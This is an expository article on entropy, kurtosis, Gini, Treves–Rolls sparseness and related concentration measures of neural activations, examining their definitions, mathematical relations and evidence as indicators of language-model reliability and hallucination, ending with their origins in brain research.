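# Entropy, Kurtosis, Gini and Treves–Rolls Sparseness as Indicators of Model Reliability

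## What is measured, and what a reliability indicator must do

A concentration measure is a single number that describes how unevenly activity is spread over the units of a neural network. Suppose four units output 10, 0, 0 and 0 for one input, and 5, 5, 5 and 5 for another. The squared outputs add up to 100 for both inputs, but one unit accounts for the whole total for the first input, while each unit accounts for a quarter of it for the second. Entropy, kurtosis, the Gini index and Treves–Rolls sparseness are four ways to measure this difference. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures income inequality, and Treves–Rolls sparseness comes from neuroscience.

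Researchers have proposed such numbers as warning signs for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An unusual reading might mean that a question is hard, that its subject is unfamiliar, or that the answer will be wrong. These numbers are appealing mostly because they require only one pass of the input through the network, with no labelled examples and no repeated sampling of answers. But published studies differ in which set of numbers inside the network they call "activity" and in what they mean by "reliable".

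### How a transformer turns tokens into vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, examined the Polish-language Bielik models for signs of missing knowledge. The smallest of these models has vectors of 1,536 numbers and 32 layers, and the largest has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 50 layers.

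Each layer adds to a token's vector and leaves the earlier contributions in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe the running total as a shared channel between components, the residual stream. If *h* is a token's vector on entering a layer, the layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')).$$

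The attention step, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. Each of several attention heads gives a weight to every token up to the current one, with the weights summing to 1, and mixes the tokens' contributions in those proportions. The MLP step (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that expands it to a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into scores for all possible next tokens, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The last hidden state is the vector at the final input token just before the output matrix is applied.

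A researcher can measure concentration in the residual stream, the MLP activations (the values of the hidden units) or the attention weights. Attention weights are proportions, so entropy applies to them directly. The other two contain negative numbers, which must first be squared or converted to absolute values. Each coordinate of the residual stream is the sum of everything that earlier layers added to it. A hidden unit of the MLP is more plausibly a distinct unit, because the nonlinear function acts on it separately. Even so, Barez and colleagues report that individual units often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so counting active units does not measure how many concepts are active.

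In many recent models Norm stands for RMSNorm, root mean square normalization, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. It divides a vector *a* of *n* entries by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain *g*:

$$\bar a_i = g_i \, \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

Doubling every entry of RMSNorm's input leaves its output unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) notes that the two agree when the mean is zero. In the common design described in *Weight Patching* (2026), the MLP receives a normalized copy of the vector but adds its output to the unnormalized stream. "The activity at layer 20" is therefore ambiguous unless the normalized or unnormalized vector is specified.

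### AUROC and linear probes

Most studies grade an indicator by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random positive case, such as a wrong answer, scores higher than a random negative case, such as a right answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A value of 0.2 is as informative as 0.8 if one knows to reverse the score. Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which shows how well the indicator separates the cases but not which cases score higher.

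The chance level can also be higher than 0.5 in practice. If a study computes a score at every layer and reports the best, luck alone will raise the reported score. Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 examples 10,000 times and picked the best layer and measure again after each shuffle. The best score exceeded about 0.70 in 5% of the shuffles.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to examine what information each layer makes available. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, so they recommend comparing it with a probe fitted to random labels.

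Probes are a useful comparison here because they can use information about which units carry the activity. A concentration measure doesn't change when the coordinates are permuted, so it reflects only how evenly the activity is spread. If a probe separates two groups almost perfectly and a concentration measure barely does, the distinguishing information is in which units carry the activity.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

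One of Brzezinka's test questions, in translation, is "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Lewandowski is a famous Polish footballer. The small Bielik models mostly fail on such athletes by identifying the person correctly but adding an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The answer is wrong even though the subject is familiar, the request is simple, and the sentence is ordinary.

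Replacing the name with "Roman Lewandowicz", the sort of plausible name that Brzezinka invented for comparison, leaves the sentence as ordinary as before but makes its subject unfamiliar, since nobody has written about him. A model that said it had no information about him would be answering correctly even though the subject is unfamiliar.

A question about Lewandowski also becomes harder when 32,000 tokens of background text precede it, even though he is no less familiar. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats long context as one of four kinds of difficulty, along with multi-step reasoning, extra answer options, and context that contradicts what the model learned in training.

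Adding a stray word such as "Promotion" before a question, as Jin and colleagues did with a question about the colour of mangoes, makes the input abnormal, though a competent model may well answer it correctly. Such an input is usually called out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training data. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines out-of-distribution detection in its original setting, image and text classifiers, as spotting test samples whose classes were absent from training. The paper then reuses two such detectors to find hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. The detectors may work for this purpose on a given benchmark, but this has to be shown, because a model can give a false answer to an ordinary question.

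The four meanings are correctness of the answer, ease of the task, familiarity of the subject and normality of the input. They often change together, which makes them easy to confuse. Adding answer options makes a question harder, but also longer and less like the model's usual input. Jin and colleagues refer to difficulty in their abstract, distribution shift in their title and familiarity in their explanation. An experiment that changes all three at once cannot show which one changed the indicator's value.

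### Two intuitions with opposite signs

Brzezinka starts from an analogy with physics, where waves in a disordered material can be localized or spread out. By this analogy, retrieving a stored fact should activate a small, selective set of units, while confabulation should spread activity across the network, so diffuse activity would be a warning sign of confabulation.

Brzezinka also explains why the naive version is probably false. For any token, most attention heads and most MLP parameters can be switched off with little effect on the output, whether or not the model has the answer. The whole network is therefore never active at once, and any difference between the two cases must be one of degree. Other researchers have also traced the distinction between known and unknown entities to a few specific directions in the activations, and a global statistic could average out that signal.

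Jin and colleagues argue the reverse, that concentrated activity is the warning sign, because training gradually spreads mastered material over many coordinates while unfamiliar material stays on a few. They trained transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts and tracked the share of energy (the sum of squared values) in the largest 5 percent of coordinates. In their largest model, the share rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 over the first 1,300 steps, then fell to about 0.278 by step 5,000 while accuracy stayed high. They interpret the rise as the model selecting useful features and the fall as consolidation, which rare material never completes.

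The toy experiment supports this explanation only weakly. At 2,500 steps, the largest model's share was 29.6 percent on memorized facts and 30.1 percent on the hardest ones, and the smaller models show no consistent ordering. The accompanying proof attributes the early phase to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's parameters, but the toy models were trained without it. The proof also concerns the average absolute activation, which falls whenever the whole vector shrinks, regardless of how evenly activation is spread across it. The observation in full-size models has more support, since all four kinds of difficulty were associated with more concentrated last hidden states across several Qwen and Llama models.

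Both accounts could be right, because they describe different vectors. Brzezinka measured MLP activations, with the best readings mostly at middle depths, while Jin and colleagues measured the residual stream at the end of the network. But in that case neither explains what concentration means in general, and a user who picks the wrong one will trust the less reliable answers. Jin and colleagues leave open whether a hallucinating model would show unusually low or high concentration.

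### Six tests of validity

An indicator has to work on data other than those its designers used to set it up, including new kinds of cases. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) applied detectors that read a model's internal states to one collection of answers (SQuAD) after fitting or tuning them on another (RAGTruth). Their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Methods without labelled training need the same test because they also have settings to tune, which for a concentration measure include the layer and the token position. Some detectors do carry over, however. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports probes that also work on text from models other than the one they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes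 for any one of five types of truth carried over to the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

A detector can score well on RAGTruth by recognizing the type of task instead of detecting hallucinations. The benchmark mixes question answering, summarization and turning structured data into prose. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86 percent of its data-to-prose answers and about half of its other answers. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags only the data-to-prose answers, and flags all of them. It reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for the leading detector, ReDeEP. Within the data-to-prose task alone, ReDeEP scored 0.40, which is worse than chance. Length can mislead in the same way. In Brzezinka's data, the number of tokens in a name is enough to separate famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 or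 0.68, depending on the tokenizer.

**Direction.** A high reading should mean the same thing in every model and layer where the indicator would be used. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Jin and colleagues found that the energy share of the largest 10 percent of coordinates rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems at the last layer (correlation 0.27) but fell slightly at layer 8 (−0.09). If users have to determine the sign for each model and layer, they need labelled examples, and the indicator loses its main advantage over a probe.

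A concentration measure should indicate reliability better than the entropy of the first answer token does, or improve a classifier that already uses that entropy. This entropy is high when many continuations are about equally likely. Calculating it from the model's output probabilities takes little compute and no access to hidden layers. On Brzezinka's famous and invented athletes, it scored between 0.68 and 0.83. Measures of concentration in the last hidden state need particular scrutiny, because the output probabilities are computed directly from that state.

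A monitor has to judge one question at a time, so average results can overstate how well it will work. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in five difficulty levels, Jin and colleagues report correlations above 0.89 between level and concentration. These correlations must describe the trend across levels, because Jin and colleagues call the effect noisy on individual examples. On DeepMath-103K, which grades problems on a finer scale, the last-layer correlations were 0.13 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.27 for the 1.5-billion one. If difficulty and concentration were normally distributed, the harder of two random problems would have the higher reading about 59 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.27, and about 54 percent at 0.13. With thousands of problems, such a trend is clearly statistically significant but nearly useless for deciding whether to trust one answer.

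**Equivalent networks.** One can rewrite a network's parameters without changing any of its outputs, and a property of the model's behaviour should not depend on which version one has. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that the gains in RMSNorm can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrix. If four coordinates are equal after division by the root mean square and have gains of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first coordinate holds 16/19 of the energy, or 84 percent, after the gains are applied. If the gains are folded into the next matrix instead, the same measurement gives 25 percent, even though the network's outputs are unchanged.

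## The measures defined, and where they agree and disagree

Let $h$ be a vector of $d$ activations, for example one token's residual stream or the hidden units of one MLP. The measures for a single vector ignore the signs and the order of its entries. Some of them start from the absolute values $|h_i|$, and others from the energy shares

$$p_i = \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2},$$

which add up to 1. Squaring favours large entries: an activation three times the size of another has nine times its energy share. Many of the disagreements between measures come down to this.

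### Eight measures of one vector

The last two columns of the table give each measure's value for the most even vector and the most concentrated vector. These two values are the ends of the measure's range.

| Measure | Formula | All entries equal in size | One active entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treves–Rolls sparseness, $a$ | $\left(\tfrac1d\sum_i \lvert h_i\rvert\right)^2 \big/ \; \tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^2$ | $1$ | $1/d$ |
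| Hoyer sparsity | $\left(\sqrt d-\sum_i\lvert h_i\rvert \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\right) \big/ \left(\sqrt d-1\right)$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| Kurtosis, $\kappa$ | $\tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^4 \big/ \left(\tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^2\right)^2$ | $1$ | $d$ |
| Inverse participation ratio (IPR) | $\sum_i p_i^2$ | $1/d$ | $1$ |
| Activation entropy, $H$ | $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ | $\ln d$ | $0$ |
| Vector effective rank | $e^{H}/d$ | $1$ | $1/d$ |
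| Gini index | $\sum_i (2i-d-1)\,\lvert h\rvert_{(i)} \big/ \left(d\sum_i\lvert h_i\rvert\right)$ | $0$ | $1-1/d$ |
| Top-k energy | sum of the largest $k$ percent of the $p_i$ | $k$ percent | $1$ |

Treves–Rolls sparseness, activation entropy and vector effective rank fall as a vector becomes more concentrated, while the other five measures rise. Readers are most likely to misread Treves–Rolls sparseness, because a high "sparseness" means an even vector. It was originally applied to the firing rates of neurons, where $a$ is 0.2 if 20 percent of the neurons fire equally and the rest are silent.

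Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, wanted a measure of sparseness whose value could be set in advance rather than calculated from the results. Non-negative matrix factorization splits a table of non-negative data into a product of two smaller non-negative tables, and Hoyer's procedure forces the results to have any chosen degree of sparseness.

The kurtosis in the table is uncentred. Statistics packages usually subtract the mean of the entries first, and many also subtract 3 from the result. Subtracting the mean makes little difference for a residual stream whose entries average about zero, but it can make a large difference for hidden units whose average is far from zero.

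In the Gini formula, $|h|_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest absolute value. Equivalently, the index is the average gap between the absolute values of two coordinates drawn at random, divided by twice the mean absolute value.

Jin and colleagues mainly use top-k energy, with $k$ set to 5 or 10. It doesn't change when energy moves among the top $k$ coordinates or among the rest.

### Matrix entropy and the two effective ranks

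All eight measures describe one token's vector. Matrix entropy describes the vectors of many tokens together. Stack the vectors of $m$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, and form $G = XX^{\top}$, which holds the inner product of every pair of tokens. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of $G$, matrix entropy is

$$-\sum_k w_k\log w_k,\qquad\text{where } w_k=\lambda_k/(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m).$$

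It is 0 if all the tokens have the same vector. It reaches $\log m$ if the vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, so its maximum depends on the number of tokens.

Matrix entropy and activation entropy have similar formulas, but one can be at its maximum when the other is 0. Suppose each of ten tokens activates a different single coordinate with equal strength. Every vector is then as concentrated as possible, so activation entropy is 0, but matrix entropy is at its maximum. If all ten tokens instead share one perfectly even vector, activation entropy is at its maximum and matrix entropy is 0. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change matrix entropy, but it generally changes every measure in the table.

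Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested matrix entropy on Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, introduced one kind of fault at a time, and ran the texts through the model. At the best layer, with the three subjects pooled, matrix entropy separated incoherent answers from the rest with an AUROC of 1.00. For the most severe factual errors, the AUROC was 0.56, although it was 0.92 on multiplication alone. The 1.00 result calls for caution because they made answers incoherent by repeating them with different numbers, which also made the text longer.

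"Effective rank" is the name of two different statistics. Jin and colleagues use it for $e^H/d$, computed from one vector. Brzezinka uses it for a property of the whole prompt, the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's normalized singular values. (Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $G$, so this is not simply the exponential of matrix entropy either. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, matrix entropy corresponds to 1.38 effective directions, and the singular values 3 and 1 give 1.75.)

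Two statistics share the name "effective rank", which makes two results look contradictory. Brzezinka found effective rank to be an unstable sign that an athlete was invented, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.94 across four models, while Jin and colleagues found that effective rank consistently tracked difficulty. The vector statistic ranks inputs exactly as activation entropy does. Brzezinka reports activation entropy as "spectral entropy", and its scores show that the vector statistic would have scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the same MLP activations.

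### Measures that are the same measure

Hoyer sparsity contains the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the length of the vector. Squaring that ratio and dividing by $d$ gives Treves–Rolls sparseness, so the ratio equals $\sqrt{da}$, and

$$\text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt d-\sqrt{da}}{\sqrt d-1}=\frac{\sqrt d\,(1-\sqrt a)}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

For vectors with the same number of entries, Hoyer sparsity rises exactly when $a$ falls. The two measures therefore rank inputs in opposite orders and separate right from wrong answers equally well, so reporting both adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

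Kurtosis and IPR are related even more simply:

$$\kappa=\frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^4}{\tfrac1{d^2}\left(\sum_i h_i^2\right)^2}=d\sum_i p_i^2=d\cdot\text{IPR}.$$

*Probing the randomness of ergodic states* (2020) uses the same identity in physics. It treats the kurtosis of a quantum state's components as a normalized IPR, because the components average close to zero and centring makes little difference. Vector effective rank is also tied to activation entropy in this way, so the eight measures give only five distinct rankings at a fixed size.

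The average absolute activation, the statistic in Jin and colleagues' proof, equals $\sqrt a$ times the root mean square of the vector. A 2 percent fall in this average can therefore mean that the whole vector shrank by 2 percent or that $a$ fell by about 4 percent.

Two measures can rank inputs identically and still give different averages and correlations. If a fraction $s$ of the coordinates is equally active and the rest are zero, $a$ is $s$ and kurtosis is $1/s$. Going from all coordinates to half of them raises kurtosis from 1 to 2, while going from 2 percent to 1 percent raises it from 50 to 100. Hurley and Rickard (2008) saw this effect in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, which compares fifteen measures from signal processing. When they measured lists of random zeros and ones, kurtosis hardly changed until the lists were nearly all zeros. The average kurtosis of a dataset therefore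 depends heavily on its few most concentrated inputs, and replacing $\kappa$ with $1/\kappa$ can change a correlation with difficulty, though it cannot change the AUROC.

### One family with two settings

Ecologists have a similar problem when they ask how many species a forest effectively contains, given that a few species may account for most of the trees. Their answer also connects the measures here. Raise each absolute activation to a power $r$, divide by the total to get shares $s_i$, and compute

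$$N=\Big(\sum_i s_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

$N$ is an effective number of active units. If $n$ units have equal shares and the others have none, $N$ equals $n$ for every $q$. When the shares are unequal, a larger $q$ gives more weight to the large ones. At $q=0$, $N$ is the number of units with non-zero shares, and as $q$ goes to infinity, $N$ depends only on the largest share. The formula is undefined at $q=1$, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy.

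With $r=2$ the shares are energy shares. Then $q=1$ gives $e^H$, which is $d$ times the vector effective rank, and $q=2$ gives $1/\text{IPR}$, or $d/\kappa$. With $r=1$ and $q=2$ the formula gives $da$, Treves–Rolls sparseness times the number of coordinates. One can also get $da$ from energy shares, by setting $q$ to ½:

$$\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}\Big)^2=\frac{\left(\sum_i|h_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}=da.$$

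So Treves–Rolls sparseness, vector effective rank and kurtosis are the same calculation on the same shares, at orders ½, 1 and 2. Since $N$ never increases as $q$ increases, every vector satisfies

$$a\;\ge\;\frac{e^H}{d}\;\ge\;\frac1\kappa,$$

which is a convenient check on code. Matrix entropy has the same setting for its eigenvalue shares, and Yeats and colleagues use order 1.

The choice of order can matter in practice. At layer 35 of the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, Brzezinka separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.972 using IPR and 0.896 using activation entropy. Both measures used the same activations and differed only in order, so the gap suggests that the two groups differed more in their largest shares than in their many small ones. But in the three smaller models, entropy did as well as IPR or better, so these results don't show that either order is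 better in general.

Unlike the measures in this family, the Gini index weights each coordinate by its rank, so the largest coordinate gets the same weight whether it is slightly larger than the next one or a hundred times larger.

### Two vectors that change places

Vectors A and B each have 100 entries. In A, one entry is 10 and the other 99 are 1. In B, 50 entries are 1 and 50 are 0.

| Measure | A | B | More concentrated |
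|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 25.5 | 2 | A |
| Effective number of units, $1/\text{IPR}$ | 3.9 | 50 | A |
| Vector effective rank | 0.20 | 0.50 | A |
| Top-5% energy | 0.52 | 0.10 | A |
| Top-10% energy | 0.55 | 0.20 | A |
| Treves–Rolls sparseness | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.25 | 0.33 | B |
| Gini index | 0.08 | 0.50 | B |

The measures disagree because of the single 10 in vector A. It contributes 10,000 of the 10,099 in the sum of fourth powers, 100 of the 199 in the sum of squares, and only 10 of the 109 in the sum of absolute values. Kurtosis therefore depends almost entirely on that coordinate, while the Gini index mostly reflects the other 99, which are equal. Within the family above, the ranking of the vectors changes at an order of about 0.6.

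Both rankings are valid. Vector A resembles a layer with one extreme coordinate, and vector B resembles a layer in which half the units are off. A researcher has to choose which of these counts as concentration before interpreting the measure. Preprocessing can also determine the ranking without the researcher noticing. Brzezinka clips activations above the 99th percentile, which would turn vector A into 100 ones and make B the more concentrated vector by every measure in the table. Centring also raises the kurtosis of A from 25.5 to 98.

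Reversals like this can happen only when the vectors' Top-$k$ energy curves cross. The largest 33 coordinates hold a larger share of the energy in A than in B, but the largest 34 hold a larger share in B. If one vector's Top-$k$ energy is at least as high as another's for every $k$, Treves–Rolls sparseness, entropy and kurtosis cannot disagree about which is more concentrated.

Jin and colleagues compared prompts whose context contradicted what Qwen2.5-3B had learned with prompts whose context did not. The contradictory prompts raised Top-5% energy by about 0.06, Top-10% energy by 0.05 and Hoyer sparsity by 0.04, and lowered vector effective rank by 0.03. All four measures are computed from the same sorted energy shares, so their agreement does not amount to four independent confirmations, but it does make it unlikely that the result depends on the choice of measure. Top-10% energy rose no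 more than Top-5% energy did, so the extra energy went to the largest 5 percent of coordinates and the next 5 percent gained none.

### What a vector of random numbers scores

If a vector's coordinates are independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, its Top-5% energy is about 0.28, so a twentieth of the coordinates hold more than a quarter of the energy. A value of 0.28 therefore doesn't show more concentration than random numbers would produce. The table gives the values for long vectors of this kind.

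| Measure | Exact value | Approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Treves–Rolls sparseness | $2/\pi$ | 0.637 |
| Hoyer sparsity | $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}$ | 0.20 |
| Kurtosis | $3$ | 3 |
| Gini index | $\sqrt2-1$ | 0.414 |
| Vector effective rank | $2e^{\gamma-2}$, with $\gamma=0.577$ | 0.482 |
| Top-5% energy | $0.05+2t\varphi(t)$, with $t=1.960$ | 0.279 |
| Top-10% energy | $0.10+2t\varphi(t)$, with $t=1.645$ | 0.439 |

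Let $z$ be a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and mean square 1. Its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and squaring that gives $a$. Hoyer sparsity then follows from the equivalence above. The average of $z^4$ is 3, which gives the kurtosis.

The Gini index can be calculated from the absolute values of two such numbers. The larger of the two averages $2/\sqrt\pi$. Their sum averages twice the mean, so the index equals the average of the larger value divided by the mean, minus 1, which is $\sqrt2-1$.

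For the entropy, each energy share is close to $z^2/d$, so $H$ is $\ln d$ minus the average of $z^2\ln z^2$. That average is $2-\ln 2-\gamma\approx0.730$. For Top-k energy, $t$ is the threshold that $|z|$ exceeds $k$ percent of the time, and $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density. Integrating $z^2\varphi(z)$ over $|z|>t$ gives the formula in the table.

Physicists use several of these values as a standard of complete disorder. *Realistic many-body quantum systems vs full random matrices* (2016) compares the states of physical models with an effective number of $d/3$ components and an entropy of $\ln(0.48\,d)$. *Exploring Hilbert-Space Fragmentation on a Superconducting Processor* (2024) derives the constant as 0.482.

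The number of coordinates has little effect at the sizes used in language models. According to *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025), the average IPR of a random vector is exactly $3/(d+2)$, so the average kurtosis is 2.9985 for 4,096 coordinates. Individual vectors of that size vary around the averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for kurtosis and 0.005 for $a$.

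Activation entropy is harder to compare across widths, even after dividing it by its maximum, $\ln d$. For Gaussian vectors, that ratio is 0.901 with 1,536 coordinates and 0.912 with 4,096, although the coordinates come from the same distribution. Vector effective rank is 0.482 at both widths.

The transformers that Jin and colleagues trained on artificial facts are close to these reference values. In the smallest model, Top-5% energy was about 0.261 and vector effective rank about 0.50, slightly more even than Gaussian numbers. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) gives a rougher figure for the Gaussian entropy, $\ln(d/2)$, which would put the effective-rank reference at 0.50 and make the model look no different from Gaussian on that measure. The largest model's Top-5% energy rose temporarily during training but was within 0.005 of the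 Gaussian 0.279 at the start and end. Its Top-10% energy peaked at 0.483 and fell to 0.442, close to the Gaussian 0.439.

Jin and colleagues take the final fall in Top-5% energy as a sign of mastery. The vectors at the end of training are not random, since the model answers about 75 percent of questions correctly from them. But Top-5% energy was almost the same at the start of training, when accuracy was near 10 percent. Top-5% energy alone therefore can't show whether an even vector reflects thorough learning or none at all.

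### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

Hurley and Rickard proposed six requirements that could guide the choice among these measures. Four go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality, and two come from earlier work by Rickard and a colleague on speech signals. The requirements apply to the absolute values of the entries and to scores that rise with concentration, so the table reverses the sign of entropy, vector effective rank and Treves–Rolls sparseness.

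| Criterion | Requirement | Measures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving part of a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers the score | Kurtosis, IPR, entropy, vector effective rank, Top-k energy |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing | None |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same positive amount to unequal entries lowers the score | None |
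| Cloning | Appending a copy of the vector changes nothing | Hoyer, IPR, entropy |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, making it larger raises the score | Top-k energy, if it is already 1 |
| Babies | Appending a zero raises the score | IPR, entropy, Top-k energy |

The results for Hoyer sparsity, IPR and the Gini index come from Hurley and Rickard, who list IPR as kurtosis. The others follow from the formulas. Their table lists Shannon entropy as failing all six criteria, partly because they did not reverse its sign, so their version rises as a vector becomes more even. They also mark it as failing Scaling, which contradicts their formula, since multiplying the whole vector by a constant does not change the energy shares.

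In the 2008 preprint, only the Gini index met all six criteria. In the journal version, Hurley and Rickard (2009) added a second measure that does, the pq-mean, which is a ratio of two kinds of average. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that a close relative, the PQ Index, also meets all six. With $p=1$ and $q=2$, the PQ Index is $1-\sqrt a$, where $a$ is Treves–Rolls sparseness, so that measure meets them too.

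A Robin Hood transfer keeps the sum of the entries and lowers the sum of their squares, so $a$ rises. Adding a constant also raises $a$, because it raises the mean $\mu$ of the absolute values but not their variance $v$, and $a=\mu^2/(\mu^2+v)$. Scaling and cloning do not change $a$ because it is a ratio of averages. Hurley and Rickard proved that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning implies Babies, so $a$ satisfies those two criteria as well.

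Hoyer sparsity fails Cloning only because of the factor $\sqrt d/(\sqrt d-1)$, which falls from 1.016 to 1.011 when the number of coordinates doubles from 4,096 to 8,192. Within one layer of one model, the number of coordinates is constant, so Cloning and Babies do not affect the comparison.

The measures disagree on the Robin Hood criterion, which requires sparseness to fall when part of a larger entry is moved to a smaller one. Such a transfer preserves the sum of the absolute values but not the energy, which is the sum of the squares. For example, moving 1 from the second entry of (10, 2, 0) to the third gives (10, 1, 1). The sum of the absolute values is still 12, and the Gini index falls from 0.56 to 0.50, as the criterion requires. But the energy drops from 104 to 102, so the first entry now accounts for 98 percent of it instead of 96. Kurtosis rises from 2.78 to 2.88 and vector effective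 rank falls from 0.39 to 0.37, both of which indicate a more concentrated vector.

If the transfer conserves energy instead, kurtosis and vector effective rank pass and the Gini index fails. In a vector with 98 entries of 1, one of 2 and one of 10, moving energy from the 2 to the 10 until they become 1 and 10.15 concentrates the energy but lowers the Gini index from 0.090 to 0.083. Hurley and Rickard describe a sparse vector as one in which a few coefficients hold most of the energy, but their proofs transfer absolute values. Of the measures here, only Treves–Rolls sparseness meets all six criteria under both readings, which is a modest argument for using it to describe vectors.

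Rising Tide also fits neural networks less well than incomes, because activations can be negative. Adding 1 to both entries of (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which turns a vector with perfectly even magnitudes into a perfectly concentrated one. The criterion holds for the absolute values, but when some activations are negative, adding a constant to every activation doesn't add the same constant to every absolute value.

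The six criteria don't mention inputs, models or answers. The Gini index meets them whether it is computed on household incomes, random numbers or the activations of an untrained network. It would still meet them if, in every model, concentrated activity meant a right answer, a wrong answer or nothing at all, so we can find out which is true only by measuring real models.

Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, put short instructions such as "You are a Math Expert." in front of tasks and measured the change in the Hoyer sparsity of the hidden states and in the entropy of the output probabilities. Across three models, the instructions typically lowered Hoyer sparsity by 0.005 to 0.015 in the early and middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, tasks with a larger drop in sparsity also tended to have a larger drop in output entropy, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3.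 In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B the correlations were close to zero. Hoyer sparsity meets all six criteria at a fixed width, but it was weakly informative about how settled the output was in one model and uninformative in the other two. The experiment did not use correctness as an outcome.

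## What brain research learned about measuring sparseness

Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls needed their measure to work out how many memories a network of neurons can hold before recall fails. They studied autoassociative networks, which recall a whole stored pattern of activity from a fragment of it. Part of the hippocampus may work this way. In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) had already used simple models to study when a network can store more memories if each memory activates fewer neurons.

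Counting the active neurons works only if every neuron is either on or off, but real neurons fire at graded rates. In *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, Treves and Rolls (1991) therefore replaced the active fraction with Treves–Rolls sparseness, $a$, which also applies to graded rates. They calculated that the number of memories a network can recall is proportional to the number of modifiable connections per neuron and, for small $a$, to $1/(a\ln(1/a))$. By that formula, lowering $a$ from 0.1 to 0.01 allows five times as many memories. The total information stored changes little, because each memory then carries less.

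In this theory, $a$ describes how a network stores its memories and helps set the limit beyond which recall fails. Treves and Rolls gave the recalled pattern a separate value, since it can be more or less concentrated than the stored one. They did not propose measuring $a$ during a single recall to check whether the recall had succeeded.

### Fourteen neurons and 68 images

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, applied the measure to recordings from two macaques. They showed the animals 23 images of faces and 45 of other scenes, and recorded 14 neurons whose strongest response to a face was more than twice their strongest response to any of the other scenes. For each neuron they calculated $a$ across the images, once with the firing rate itself and once with the increase over the spontaneous rate, which is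 how fast the neuron fires before an image appears. The table gives the averages over the 14 neurons.

| Images | $a$ from firing rates | $a$ after subtracting the spontaneous rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 23 faces | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 45 other scenes | 0.80 | 0.35 |

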